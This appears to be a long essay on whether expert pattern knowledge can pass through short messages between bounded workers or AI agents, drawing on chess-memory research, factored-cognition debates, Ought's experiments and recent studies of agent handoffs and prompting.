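Experiments with artificial learners are fairly consistent with this. In *Language and Experience* (2025), computer agents passed on advice about ten games over ten generations. They improved in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, but sometimes got worse again in two of them. In one of these two, many rules interacted, and a single wrong push could make the level impossible to finish, even for an agent that knew the rules. The researchers found that progress was more stable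 in games whose workings were easier to put into words.

People in the human chains had some advantages that short-lived workers may lack. The knappers had the same kind of hands as their tutors, spoke the same language and had spent their lives picking up and hitting things. The knappers and wheel builders also did the whole task, so a knapper could see whether a flake had come off and a wheel builder could read the wheel's speed. A worker who handles one small piece of a question may never find out whether the final answer was right, which would leave her no way to correct any wrong advice she had received.

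In another respect, the experiments overstate how much skill is lost along a chain. The fifth knapper had to learn from the fourth, but a worker who knows where to find the first tutor's lesson could go straight to it. This does not help programmers who take over a stranger's half-finished code, because much of what they need to know concerns the latest state of the work.

*TerraLingua* (2026) offers some evidence that access to earlier work matters. In simulated populations of language-model agents, long lines of development appeared when agents could reuse and extend what others had made, but the lines stayed short and fragmented when agents could communicate only by messages. However, the researchers measured development by tracing which products built on earlier ones, so agents without access to those products were bound to score badly, whatever they had learned from the messages.

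## How many patterns an expert holds, and whether one worker could hold them

A worker who can look up what earlier workers wrote does not have to learn everything from the most recent one. An expert might pass on all the patterns she recognizes, if somebody could write them down and the next worker could learn them. Whether this is practical depends partly on how many patterns there are. One chick sexer counted 45 types for each sex, but few experts could give a number. The best-known estimates are for chess, where anyone can record a position exactly.

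### Five seconds at a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them. He also found that after seeing a position from a game for five seconds, masters could put nearly all the pieces back from memory.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner, using positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games. After one look, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

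The master therefore didn't have an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw a real position as a few chunks, much as people in the grammar experiments seem to have taken in familiar pairs of letters. Someone who can hold only five things in mind can remember 20 pieces if each thing is a pattern of four pieces.

Later research found that experts have a slight advantage even on random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* attributes this advantage to small patterns that survive by chance. This supports the theory, because a player who knows more patterns should recognise more of them.

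### Where one pattern ends

Chase and Simon wanted to know which pieces the master saw together, but he could not have told them reliably. They had the players copy a position onto an empty board while the original stayed in view, and assumed that a player takes in one pattern at each glance. Players usually placed pieces from the same glance within two seconds of each other, and took longer when they looked back at the original between pieces. In the memory test, where there were no glances to count, Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new pattern.

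They checked this rule by looking at each pair of pieces a player placed one after the other. They recorded whether one piece attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on neighbouring squares, and whether they were the same colour or kind. Pairs placed in quick succession had far more of these connections than pairs picked at random from the same positions. Pairs separated by a long pause were much closer to chance.

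More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three types: chains of pawns, a castled king with the pieces sheltering it, and clusters of pieces of one colour. His first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks per position, nearly eight compared with their five or six. This difference in number did not fit the theory, which predicted that the players would differ only in the size of their chunks.

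### From a program to 50,000 patterns

Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin then wrote a program, MAPP, that did the memory test. As the Chess Programming Wiki describes it, the program took one prominent piece at a time and checked whether the pieces around it formed a pattern it already held. If they did, it stored a label for the pattern, up to a limit of seven, and later used the labels to rebuild the position.

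The program recalled about as many pieces as a good amateur. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its performance to estimate that an expert would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, note that other writers often reduce this range to 50,000, which is roughly the number of words an educated person knows.

An extrapolation like this is bound to be imprecise, because a small error in measuring recall becomes a large error in the number of patterns. In CHREST, a later program of the same family, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, a program that falls ten points short of a master needs four times as many patterns, and one that falls fifteen points short needs eight times as many. The figure of 50,000 is also the number that a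 particular kind of program would need, and nobody has counted the patterns in a player's memory.

### Holding's objection

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the true number of patterns might be as low as 2,500. A player would need far fewer if one stored pattern could serve for both colours, and for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Squares are named by a letter and a number, with a to h running from left to right and 1 to 8 running up the board, as seen from White's side. A white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 is in much the same situation as a black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

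In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) tested whether players' patterns are tied to particular squares by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right preserves nearly everything that matters in the game, including which pieces attack and defend one another, but puts the pieces on less familiar squares. Masters recalled 77% of the pieces in positions with left and right as usual and 63% in swapped ones. Good amateurs recalled 35% and 28%. CHREST, a computer model that stores every pattern with its exact squares, lost 11 percentage points on the swapped positions, and the players lost an average of 10. Players' patterns therefore seem to be tied to particular squares, which makes the estimate of 2,500 patterns hard to defend.

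The experiment is less conclusive about colour. When Gobet and Simon swapped White's and Black's arrangements, the players did about as well as on the original positions, as Holding would expect if one pattern served for both colours. But CHREST, which stores the colours separately, lost only two points, so a player who stored them separately might not have done noticeably worse either. Holding could still be right that the total number of patterns should be about half as large.

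### Templates

The original theory also had trouble explaining how much strong players could remember. In Gobet and Simon's *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), players saw up to five positions for five seconds each before recalling them. The experts remembered more pieces than a handful of small chunks could hold.

The 1998 study also found much larger chunks than Chase and Simon had. It tested 26 players, who placed the pieces on a computer screen with a mouse. The masters got 92% of the pieces right in real positions, and their largest chunk averaged about 17 pieces. The 1973 master's largest chunk in recall had been seven pieces. Gobet and Simon suspected that this number was lower because he was out of practice and because a player using real pieces can place only as many at a time as fit in his hand.

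They concluded that patterns a player meets often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of pieces and slots for details that vary from game to game. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* shows one that CHREST learned. Its core has 13 pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7, and its slots can record, for example, where a white rook stands. According to the theory, a player can fill a slot in about a quarter of a second but may need hours to learn the template. Gobet and Simon expected masters to have several thousand templates as well as their smaller patterns.

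*Chunks in expert memory*, a later experiment that used both a real board and a screen, supports part of this account. Players usually put back no more than three chunks, as the template theory predicts. The total number of patterns an expert holds is still uncertain. The version of CHREST that learned the template above held 300,000, six times the usual estimate, but a program's contents are only indirect evidence of what a person remembers.

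### The library in bytes

Chess has six kinds of piece in two colours, and a board has 64 squares, so a piece on a square is one of 12 × 64 = 768 possibilities. A bit records a choice between two alternatives, so recording one of 768 takes log₂ 768, or about 9.6 bits. A pattern of four pieces takes about 38 bits, and 50,000 patterns take about 1.9 million bits. At eight bits to the byte, that is about 240 kilobytes, much less than a typical phone photograph.

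The other estimates give these totals, if every pattern has four pieces:

| Estimate | Patterns | Storage | Time to learn at 8 seconds each | Length as a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 2,500 | 12 KB | 6 hours | 30,000 tokens |
| Simon and Gilmartin, lowest | 10,000 | 48 KB | 22 hours | 120,000 tokens |
| The usual figure | 50,000 | 240 KB | 111 hours | 600,000 tokens |
| Simon and Gilmartin, highest | 100,000 | 480 KB | 222 hours | 1.2 million tokens |
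| CHREST's larger library | 300,000 | 1.4 MB | 667 hours | 3.6 million tokens |

Templates would add little to the storage needed. A core of 13 pieces takes about 125 bits, so 5,000 cores would add less than 80 kilobytes.

But this list records only arrangements, and a pattern helps a player because it suggests what to do. Recording one move takes 12 bits, six for the square a piece leaves and six for the square it goes to, so one move for each of 50,000 patterns adds 75 kilobytes. Many patterns would need more than a move, such as a plan or a warning, and the right move often depends on the rest of the board.

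Near matches are a bigger problem. A king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h3 does not match the pattern with a pawn on h2 instead of h3, although a player would see at once that the two are alike. A four-piece pattern has 240 variants with one piece on a different square, ignoring the rules about where pawns can stand. Some of these changes hardly matter and others expose the king to attack. Listing all the variants of 50,000 patterns would take 12 million entries, and somebody would still have to judge each one.

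### Ten minutes or a million tokens

Suppose one of Ought's workers spends ten of his fifteen minutes reading the library and five on the task. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for English prose, he would read about 14,000 characters. A pattern such as "Kg1 Pf2 Pg2 Ph2" takes 16 characters, including the line break, so he could read about 900 patterns, less than 2% of 50,000.

Gobet and Simon assume in their model that a person needs about eight seconds to learn a new pattern, or chunk, which allows only 75 in ten minutes. At that rate, learning 50,000 chess patterns would take 111 hours, nearly three working weeks, but players need almost a decade to reach a professional level. They have to discover the patterns for themselves and also learn what each one is good for, which a list of arrangements would not teach them.

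A language model can take in much more at once. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The table allows three tokens for each piece and its square, so the usual estimate of 50,000 patterns comes to 600,000 tokens. Several companies offer models that accept about a million tokens in one prompt, which is enough for all 50,000 patterns and some moves, but not for Simon and Gilmartin's highest estimate.

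### Holding the library and using it

A model can accept a long prompt and still fail to use what is in it. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and his colleagues published a test called NoLiMa, which hides one relevant sentence in a long text. The sentence might say that somebody lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. The sentence doesn't mention Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models scored less than half what they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

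Those models are old, and newer ones may do much better. Still, a worker with a library of chess patterns would face a similar difficulty whenever a position resembled an entry without matching it, and his library would be nearly twenty times as long as those texts.

The worker might not need to read the whole library. MAPP and CHREST find a pattern by sorting the pieces through a series of tests, much as a botanist identifies a plant with a key. Sixteen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 65,536 possibilities, so a well-made index could in principle lead to any one of 50,000 patterns in 16 steps. The worker could follow pointers from one question to the next and open only the entry he needed. But the index would have to allow for near matches, because a small difference, such as a pawn on h3, could otherwise lead him to the wrong part of the library.

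A chess player also has to look patterns up repeatedly. Holding objected that recognising the position on the board can suggest only the next move, whereas good players think several moves ahead. He and Reynolds had players study random positions, and the stronger players chose better moves though they remembered the positions no better. Gobet and Simon replied that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while thinking ahead, so a test of memory for the starting position misses much of what the patterns contribute. They agreed with Holding that skill requires both recognition and search. A worker who considered 30 imagined positions would have to consult the library 30 times and then decide which of the resulting moves was best.

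### Why the sum does not work for X-rays

The index works in chess because a question such as "Is there a white pawn on g2?" has a definite answer. Chess notation is so exact that one player in the 1998 study, who had trouble with the mouse, could dictate the squares while the experimenter placed the pieces. A radiologist could not dictate an X-ray well enough for someone to redraw it.

A radiologist could send the image itself. An X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, with 12 bits of brightness per pixel, takes up six million bytes, 25 times as much as the whole chess library. Most of those bytes have nothing to do with the diagnosis, but radiologists have no agreed notation, like the one for chess positions, for recording only the part that matters.

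Chess masters cannot easily describe their patterns either. De Groot and Gobet found that masters who reported their thoughts almost never mentioned the clusters of pieces that the memory tests revealed. Researchers could still identify the clusters by recording where players put each piece and how long they paused before placing it. This method would not work with radiologists, who cannot rebuild an X-ray piece by piece.

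An album of labelled images would need no notation, but its size would depend on how much a reader could learn from each image. Pigeons could learn to spot specks of calcium from twenty breast X-rays, but not to judge lumps.

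## Sending examples through short messages and pointers

No bounded worker could read the whole chess library or a large album of X-rays, but many workers could share the reading and send one another what they found. People discussing factored cognition in 2018 soon objected to such plans, arguing that some skills only work on a whole problem. Their standard example was translation.

### The argument from translation

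Someone who has seen many phrases alongside their translations learns to predict one from the other. *Universality and security amplification* points out that she may have access to what she has learned only by using it, in which case she cannot divide the work into parts for other people. Christiano credits the example to Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) compares such knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a large neural network, which are useful only when the network receives the kind of input it learned from.

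Applied to our translator from German, the argument runs like this:

1. Her feel for *doch* works only when she reads a whole sentence in its context.
2. The workers see only pieces of sentences.
3. The group has no other way to get the same knowledge.
4. So the group will translate worse than she does.

People can sometimes apply tacit knowledge without seeing a whole problem. The students in Perruchet and Pacteau's experiments could not state the grammar, but their ratings of isolated letter pairs contained most of the information they needed to sort the strings. *Doch* is harder to judge in isolation because its effect depends on whether the sentence is a command, a statement or a reply. If someone asked the translator about the word alone, she could only list the possibilities. She could say more if she were given two whole sentences to compare, such as *Komm mal vorbei* and *Komm doch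 mal vorbei*.

Workers may see whole sentences or only pieces of them, depending on the character limit. Ought's limit of 400 characters leaves room for *Komm doch mal vorbei*, which has 20, and several sentences of context. With that limit, the argument applies mainly to knowledge that draws on many pages at once, such as how a character in a novel has been speaking to his brother.

The group may also be able to reach the translator's answer in other ways. In an online exchange about the example, Christiano sketched how workers could find the meaning of a sentence that none of them reads in full. They split it in two at every possible place, ask for the likely meanings of both parts, and judge which combinations make sense. Other workers split the parts in the same way, and some look up similar constructions in a large collection of sentences.

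*Komm doch mal vorbei* contains ten phrases, counting single words and the whole sentence. Only the whole sentence includes both *Komm* and *vorbei*, which together mean "drop by". Workers could still connect the two words, because a dictionary lists the verb *vorbeikommen*. To recover the friendly tone, they would have to find similar sentences and notice what those share.

Christiano also tried his method on an English sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". A less obvious reading is that the children merely tended not to sit still. He doubted that the workers could find this reading without a very large search for other uses of the idiom. The full sentence has 20 words, and there are almost 1.8 billion ways to divide it step by step into single words. But it contains only 210 different phrases, so a group that stored its answers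 could avoid most of the work.

### Accepting the loss

Christiano's reply is to "go on breaking tasks down anyway". He accepts that translations will get worse, and that a group limited to small enough pieces may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Each worker could answer perhaps the billion most common questions. Christiano thinks this may be good enough if a large group of such workers can still reason about anything, learn the missing skills from outside data, and store them in a trained model.

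Wei Dai objects that, besides losing the ability to translate, the workers could misread their own instructions. People with a shallow understanding of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so the group might not realise that it should ask. He argues that learning from outside experts doesn't obviously help, because large pieces of an expert's work bring back the security risk that led Christiano to use small ones, and small pieces leave out what the group needs.

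In the discussion below Wei Dai's post, Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive. He agreed that a small core of simple questions would not be enough to detect ambiguities reliably, but hoped that the group would detect them more reliably as it grew.

Correcting errors is also a problem. If a customer sends back a bad translation, a group of workers has to find out whose answer was wrong, whereas training a neural network adjusts all the weights that contributed to the error. One participant in the discussion suggested starting from the corrected translation, asking which changes to the sub-answers would have produced it, and repeating this at each level below. Another replied that people who repair translation software use their own feel for the language to judge whether an intermediate result is sensible, and these workers would not have that feel.

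### How small a safe message is

William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer, the person who handles a question and delegates parts of it. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and passes everything else on unread.

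The tighter limit is meant to keep out messages that could corrupt a worker, such as a clever but misleading argument. One person looking for such messages could write a question every 30 seconds, or about 200,000 a year, so ten people could write two million. Christiano guesses that people aiming for dangerous questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by picking at random. He therefore thinks people could check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would feel fairly safe relying on that number and unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰.

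Choosing one item from 10⁸ takes about 27 bits, and choosing one from 10³⁰ takes about 100. Saunders calculates that this range is roughly 5 to 20 arbitrary letters, 2 to 7 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 6 to 24 pixels in 16 shades of grey. He also gives 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is more predictable. That seems high, since one bit per letter, a common estimate for English, gives closer to 5 to 18 words. By the same estimate, Ought's 400 characters hold about 400 bits, so its workers would have been well outside the range that Christiano considered safe.

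A lookup table listing a low-bandwidth overseer's response to every possible input could replace the overseer. Saunders concluded that if no number of copies of such a table could do a task, these overseers couldn't do it either. They can use tacit knowledge only where it shows up in a response to a tiny input. He no longer thought it accurate to say that the AI would learn to reason from humans. People would have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

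Christiano's mathematics shows why small pieces are hard on examples. He defines the complexity of a question as *k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*), where *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that someone choosing questions at random would choose *Q*. He assumes that half the time, this person thinks of a larger question and takes one of its *N* sub-questions. If a sub-question *Q*′ could have come from any of the larger questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, then

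*µ*(*Q*′) ≥ (1/2*N*) Σ *µ*(*Q*ᵢ)

*Q*′ is therefore simpler than the question it actually came from if that question contributes less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum. With 16 sub-questions, the limit is 1/32, so each sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about the larger one.

The sub-question "When did it happen?" leaves out enough context that a reader can't guess the larger question, which could be about the Great Depression or the Spanish flu. A sub-question that quotes a German sentence and asks how friendly it sounds probably leaves out too little, since anyone who reads it can guess the larger question. The rule that makes questions simpler therefore removes much of the context a translator relies on.

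### Classifying a picture from its pixels

Christiano thought that workers could get around a similar difficulty with pictures. Saunders quotes him describing a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily after three rounds. A group of workers could follow the same steps in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to cat.

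OpenAI built a simpler version in 2018. Two debaters who could see a whole image took turns revealing pixels to a judge, who had to identify the image from only those few pixels.

The debaters in both versions already know how to recognise the image, so these games are better evidence that short messages can justify a judgement than that workers without the skill could reach it. A critic of Christiano's argument gave the example of photographs of two people who look alike. Friends of the two can tell them apart but may be unable to name any difference, and would then have nothing to tell the judge.

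Christiano has challenged critics to name a kind of understanding that many short-lived people could not collectively hold well enough to answer the same questions as one long-lived person. He recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had suggested calculus. Christiano answered that people can divide among themselves anything they can formalise, and that intuition only helps them reach conclusions faster than they would by formal steps.

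This answer works well for calculus, but a doctor's eye for skin lesions might be a better candidate. Workers could divide up thousands of labelled photographs, each compare a new lesion with a few of them, and report the closest matches. But training changed which lesions Jacoby and Kellman's students judged to be alike, so untrained workers might report the wrong matches even with every photograph the doctor had seen.

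### From 2,000 messages to four

If every character carried a full byte, the 240-kilobyte chess library would fill 600 messages of 400 characters. In human-readable notation, each pattern takes 16 characters, so a message holds 25 patterns and the library needs 2,000 messages. A pattern takes 38 bits, so a low-bandwidth overseer limited to 27 bits could not read a single pattern, and an overseer limited to 100 bits could read two.

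Pointers make it unnecessary to send all this. Suppose each message lists 25 headings, each with a pointer to another list. After reading four such messages, a worker could reach any of 390,625 entries. But someone would have to write headings of about 16 characters that told the worker which pointer to follow.

Ought's *Patchwork* is a program for answering questions by splitting them into sub-questions. At each step, a person sees a question, some notes and any sub-questions already asked. Other material stays behind locked pointers, such as `$a1` for the answer to the first sub-question. The person can ask a sub-question, rewrite the notes, unlock a pointer or reply to the question.

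Suppose `$1` is a German sentence and `$2` a collection of translated examples. The work might go like this:

1. Anna, who has opened neither, asks, "Which entry in `$2` is most like `$1`?"
2. Without waiting for the answer, she asks, "How would you translate `$1`, using `$a1` as a model?"
3. Ben takes her first question. He unlocks the sentence and the list of headings, follows the most promising heading and replies with a pointer to one entry.
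4. Carla takes the other question. She unlocks the sentence and Ben's entry, and writes a translation.
5. Anna replies with a pointer to Carla's translation, which she never has to read.

The collection can be any size, since nobody reads more than a few entries. But Ben has to recognise which example will help, and most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do this without a hint. If *Nehmen Sie ruhig noch ein Stück* is filed under *ruhig*, he may never find it when he is working on a sentence with *doch*. Carla's job is easier because she knows her example is supposed to apply.

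*Patchwork* also assumes that a person who sees the same thing twice will do the same thing both times, so it stores each action and repeats it automatically. This can save a lot of work when locked pointers hide the details, because different problems then look the same.

Ought reported an extreme case with Affable, the program's successor. Its developer, Derek Elkins, used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a small formal language for describing functions. Affable could then use the stored steps to evaluate any other expression automatically. Two examples were enough because a few rules cover every expression, and each rule works the same way whatever the pointers hide. Translation doesn't reduce to a few recurring steps like this, because the translator usually needs to see the hidden words.

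Language models now also use something like pointers. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a long prompt is stored as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes commands to inspect parts of it and can send pieces to further model calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-5-mini used this method to outperform the larger GPT-5 on difficult tests with long texts, at a lower cost per question. This is encouraging for workers who need to find information, but learning a skill from the examples in a long text is a different task from finding a fact in it.

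### Mosaic and Relay

By July 2018, Ought had tried splitting questions only in informal trials with one person at a time. It then tested two web apps with groups. In Mosaic, people split questions into sub-questions, as in *Patchwork*. In Relay, they worked on a problem one after another.

The seven Mosaic sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including discussion. The groups solved only a few of the problems they attempted, because splitting up the reading questions was slow and each session lasted just an hour. The 90-second limit also made people frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. To save time in later sessions, Ought added "oracles", participants with full information who answered the sub-questions that would teach the researchers least.

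Relay used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and programming. In one of the simpler ones, the solver has to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then left the work to somebody else. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, of which they solved four.

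The low success rate is hard to interpret because many chains may have ended too soon. The attempts totalled about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per problem on average, and the organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts.

More time did not always help. On one puzzle, 41 people took turns, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. The program had become so large and complicated that the mistake was difficult to find in ten minutes. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

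Ought cautioned that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, that strangers introduced errors into one another's code, and that most people needed several turns to learn to prepare the work for the next player instead of pushing ahead. It said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the Mosaic sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

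Neither experiment tested whether examples can teach a worker a skill the group needs. The Mosaic participants could already read English, and Relay relied on people who could already program.

In January 2020, Ought reported a test of whether people can judge an argument one step at a time. It wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. The participants exposed some false claims by rejecting implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

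### Agents that take over unfinished work

Experiments with AI agents can compare different kinds of message more systematically. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, language models play 56 small text games with hidden rules. One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. In a preliminary check, a model without help won 0.6% of its games. When given a summary of the rules of at most 300 characters, it won 95.8%, so a short message could contain everything the model needed.

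The main experiment compared two conditions. In one, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered them all. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent left a 300-character note for the next. The starting position changed every round, so a note was useful only if it contained something general. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

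Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. In one variation, each new agent received the full record of earlier rounds, and the chain did as well as the single agent. In the other, agents still received only 300 characters, but whoever wrote the note could read the full record. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, and one model's notes contained 47% of the facts about a game instead of 24%. Telling the writers to include evidence, or to keep a list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

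This is a good reason to give workers a pointer to the original record as well as the latest summary. The pointer helps less if they have no time to read the record. The writers in this experiment had time, and the designers had made sure that the rules would fit into a note, which nobody can do for *doch*. Even so, several of the designers' own notes listed every rule but didn't help the model until the designers reworded them.

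A longer record is not always better. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had one model start repairing a program and another finish. They used a weaker and a stronger model from the Claude family, and another such pair from the GPT family. The second model always received the partly edited program, but not always the record of how the first had worked on it. These are the percentages of repairs that passed the tests:

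| | Weaker to stronger, Claude | Weaker to stronger, GPT | Stronger to weaker, Claude | Stronger to weaker, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| First model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| No record | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The weaker models did better when they could see how the stronger ones had worked, while the stronger models did better without the weaker ones' records. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, in which worked solutions help beginners but can hinder people who know more. But a record also contains facts about the particular repair, such as which files matter. To find out whether the weaker models had learned any skill, someone would have to test them afterwards on a different program.

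*AgentBaton* (2026) compares sending a second model the full record with pointing it to a file that contains the record. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, the file generally worked at least as well and usually cost much less. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, the full record was usually better if the stronger model was GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3. Results were mixed for the third stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because some of its reasoning is hidden. Weaker models may be worse at judging what to look up, which could explain the difference between the two directions. If so, pointers may be least useful to the workers who most need the examples.

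## Demonstrations against written instructions between language models

A language model that hands a job to a fresh instance of itself can include finished examples in the message or describe what to do. Researchers spent several years studying examples, while the people who build AI agents came to rely mainly on descriptions. Several experiments from 2026 help to show how useful each method is.

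### One job explained twice

Suppose the translation agency's client who hates contractions sends in some German dialogue. A model that has worked for this client before wants to pass the job to a new instance. It could send three finished translations:

- *Das ist doch klar.* → But that is obvious.
- *Ich kann doch nicht zaubern.* → I cannot work miracles, you know.
- *Komm doch mal vorbei.* → Why not drop by some time?

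Or it could write, "Translate into natural spoken English, but never use a contraction."

The next sentence is *Das geht doch nicht*, which most translators would render as "But that won't do." An instance given the description should write "But that will not do." An instance given the examples first has to notice that all three avoid an obvious contraction ("that's", "can't" and "why don't you"). It might instead decide that the client likes formal English and write "That is unacceptable."

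The description leaves out how to handle *doch*. The examples show three ways to handle it without the sender having to explain any of them. But if the new instance already handles German well, it doesn't need these examples.

### From a few examples to thousands

In 2020, Tom Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI showed that their model GPT-3 could do many tasks without special training if the prompt contained examples, typically 10 to 100. This became known as few-shot prompting.

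It was unclear whether models learned the task from the examples in their prompts. In 2022, Sewon Min and her colleagues replaced the correct labels in such examples with random ones and found that models usually did only slightly worse on classification and multiple-choice questions. The examples still showed what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to format them. A person could not learn to sex chicks from randomly labelled photographs, so the models must have relied largely on what they had already learned in training. In 2023, other researchers reported that larger models were more likely to follow examples with reversed labels.

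By 2024, prompts could hold far more text, and researchers at Google DeepMind tried many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt. It beat few-shot prompting on a wide range of tasks.

Many models now reason at length before they answer, and examples may not help them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported that examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse. It advised users to describe the problem and the format they wanted instead. DeepSeek gave no figures for this, and newer models may behave differently.

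Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) note in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that prompts now consist mostly of instructions, procedures and earlier conversation. Agents also do much longer tasks, which take a lot of work to demonstrate.

### The price of a description

Nguyen and colleagues measure a description by the number of demonstrations it replaces, which they call its effective sample size. If a model does as well with a description and two demonstrations as with twelve demonstrations alone, the description has an effective sample size of ten.

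This value depends on the description's specificity and reliability. Specificity is how little the description leaves open, assuming it is about the right task. Reliability is the probability that it is about the right task, since an instruction may be out of date or meant for another job.

Their main example resembles the trainee chick sexer's weighted sum of size and shape, but with five features. Each feature has a hidden weight, and the output is the weighted sum plus random noise. A demonstration consists of five feature values and the resulting output. The description is an estimate of all five weights. If the true weights typically lie within τ of the estimate, the description's specificity is *c* = 1/τ², so an estimate good to within 0.1 has a specificity of 100.

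To price this description, Nguyen and colleagues compare the average squared error of the best possible predictions:

1. With the description alone, each weight adds an error of 0.1² = 0.01, which makes 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.
2. With *t* demonstrations and no description, a learner who starts out knowing almost nothing has an error of 5/(*t* − 6).
3. The errors are equal when *t* − 6 = 100, so the description is worth 106 demonstrations.

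For *d* features, the value is *c* + *d* + 1. The extra *d* + 1 is there because demonstrations with random inputs give more information about some combinations of features than about others. The description would be a much shorter message than the demonstrations, since it contains five numbers and 106 demonstrations contain 636.

Suppose there is one chance in ten that the description belongs to a different task. Without demonstrations, the learner cannot tell whether it does, and the best she can do is multiply the described weights by 0.9. Her expected error rises from 0.05 to about 9.5, and about 95% of that comes from the one case in ten in which the description is wrong. Making the description more precise now hardly helps. Narrowing τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the value of a reliable description from 5.9 to 106 demonstrations, but raises that of the unreliable one only from 4.1 to about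 4.7.

Demonstrations can rescue an unreliable description, because they help the learner to judge whether it is about the right task. These are the values of four descriptions before and after the learner has seen 100 demonstrations:

| Description of the five weights | Worth before any demonstrations | Worth after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, certainly the right task | 106 | 103 |
| Precise, 10% chance of the wrong task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
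| Vague, certainly the right task | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Precise about three weights, silent on two | 3.2 | 44.0 |

The rule about contractions is most like the description in the last row, because it specifies part of the task and leaves the rest open. Such a description is more useful when demonstrations fill in what it omits. Nguyen and colleagues also advise including demonstrations with any instruction that might be wrong.

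The calculation assumes that the sender can write down the weights. Our translator cannot do that for *doch*, even if it would save many demonstrations. The calculation also assumes that the sender describes either the right task or the wrong one, but a real instruction may be right about the tone and wrong about the spelling.

### Models with and without reasoning

To test whether language models use descriptions this well, Nguyen and colleagues gave six of them an easier task, estimating a hidden average. In each of 200 tasks, the prompt contained some numbers scattered around the average with a standard deviation of 60. Some prompts also included a sentence giving an estimate of the average and the standard deviation of that estimate.

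For example, the estimate might be 510 with a standard deviation of 10, and the only number shown 570. The estimate is as informative as (60/10)² = 36 numbers, so the best answer is (36 × 510 + 570)/37, or about 512. A model that weighted the estimate and the number shown equally would answer 540.

None of the five models tested without reasoning got a third of the value from descriptions this precise. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B predicted almost as accurately as the ideal learner. Claude Haiku 5.5 did noticeably worse when it was given only one number, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

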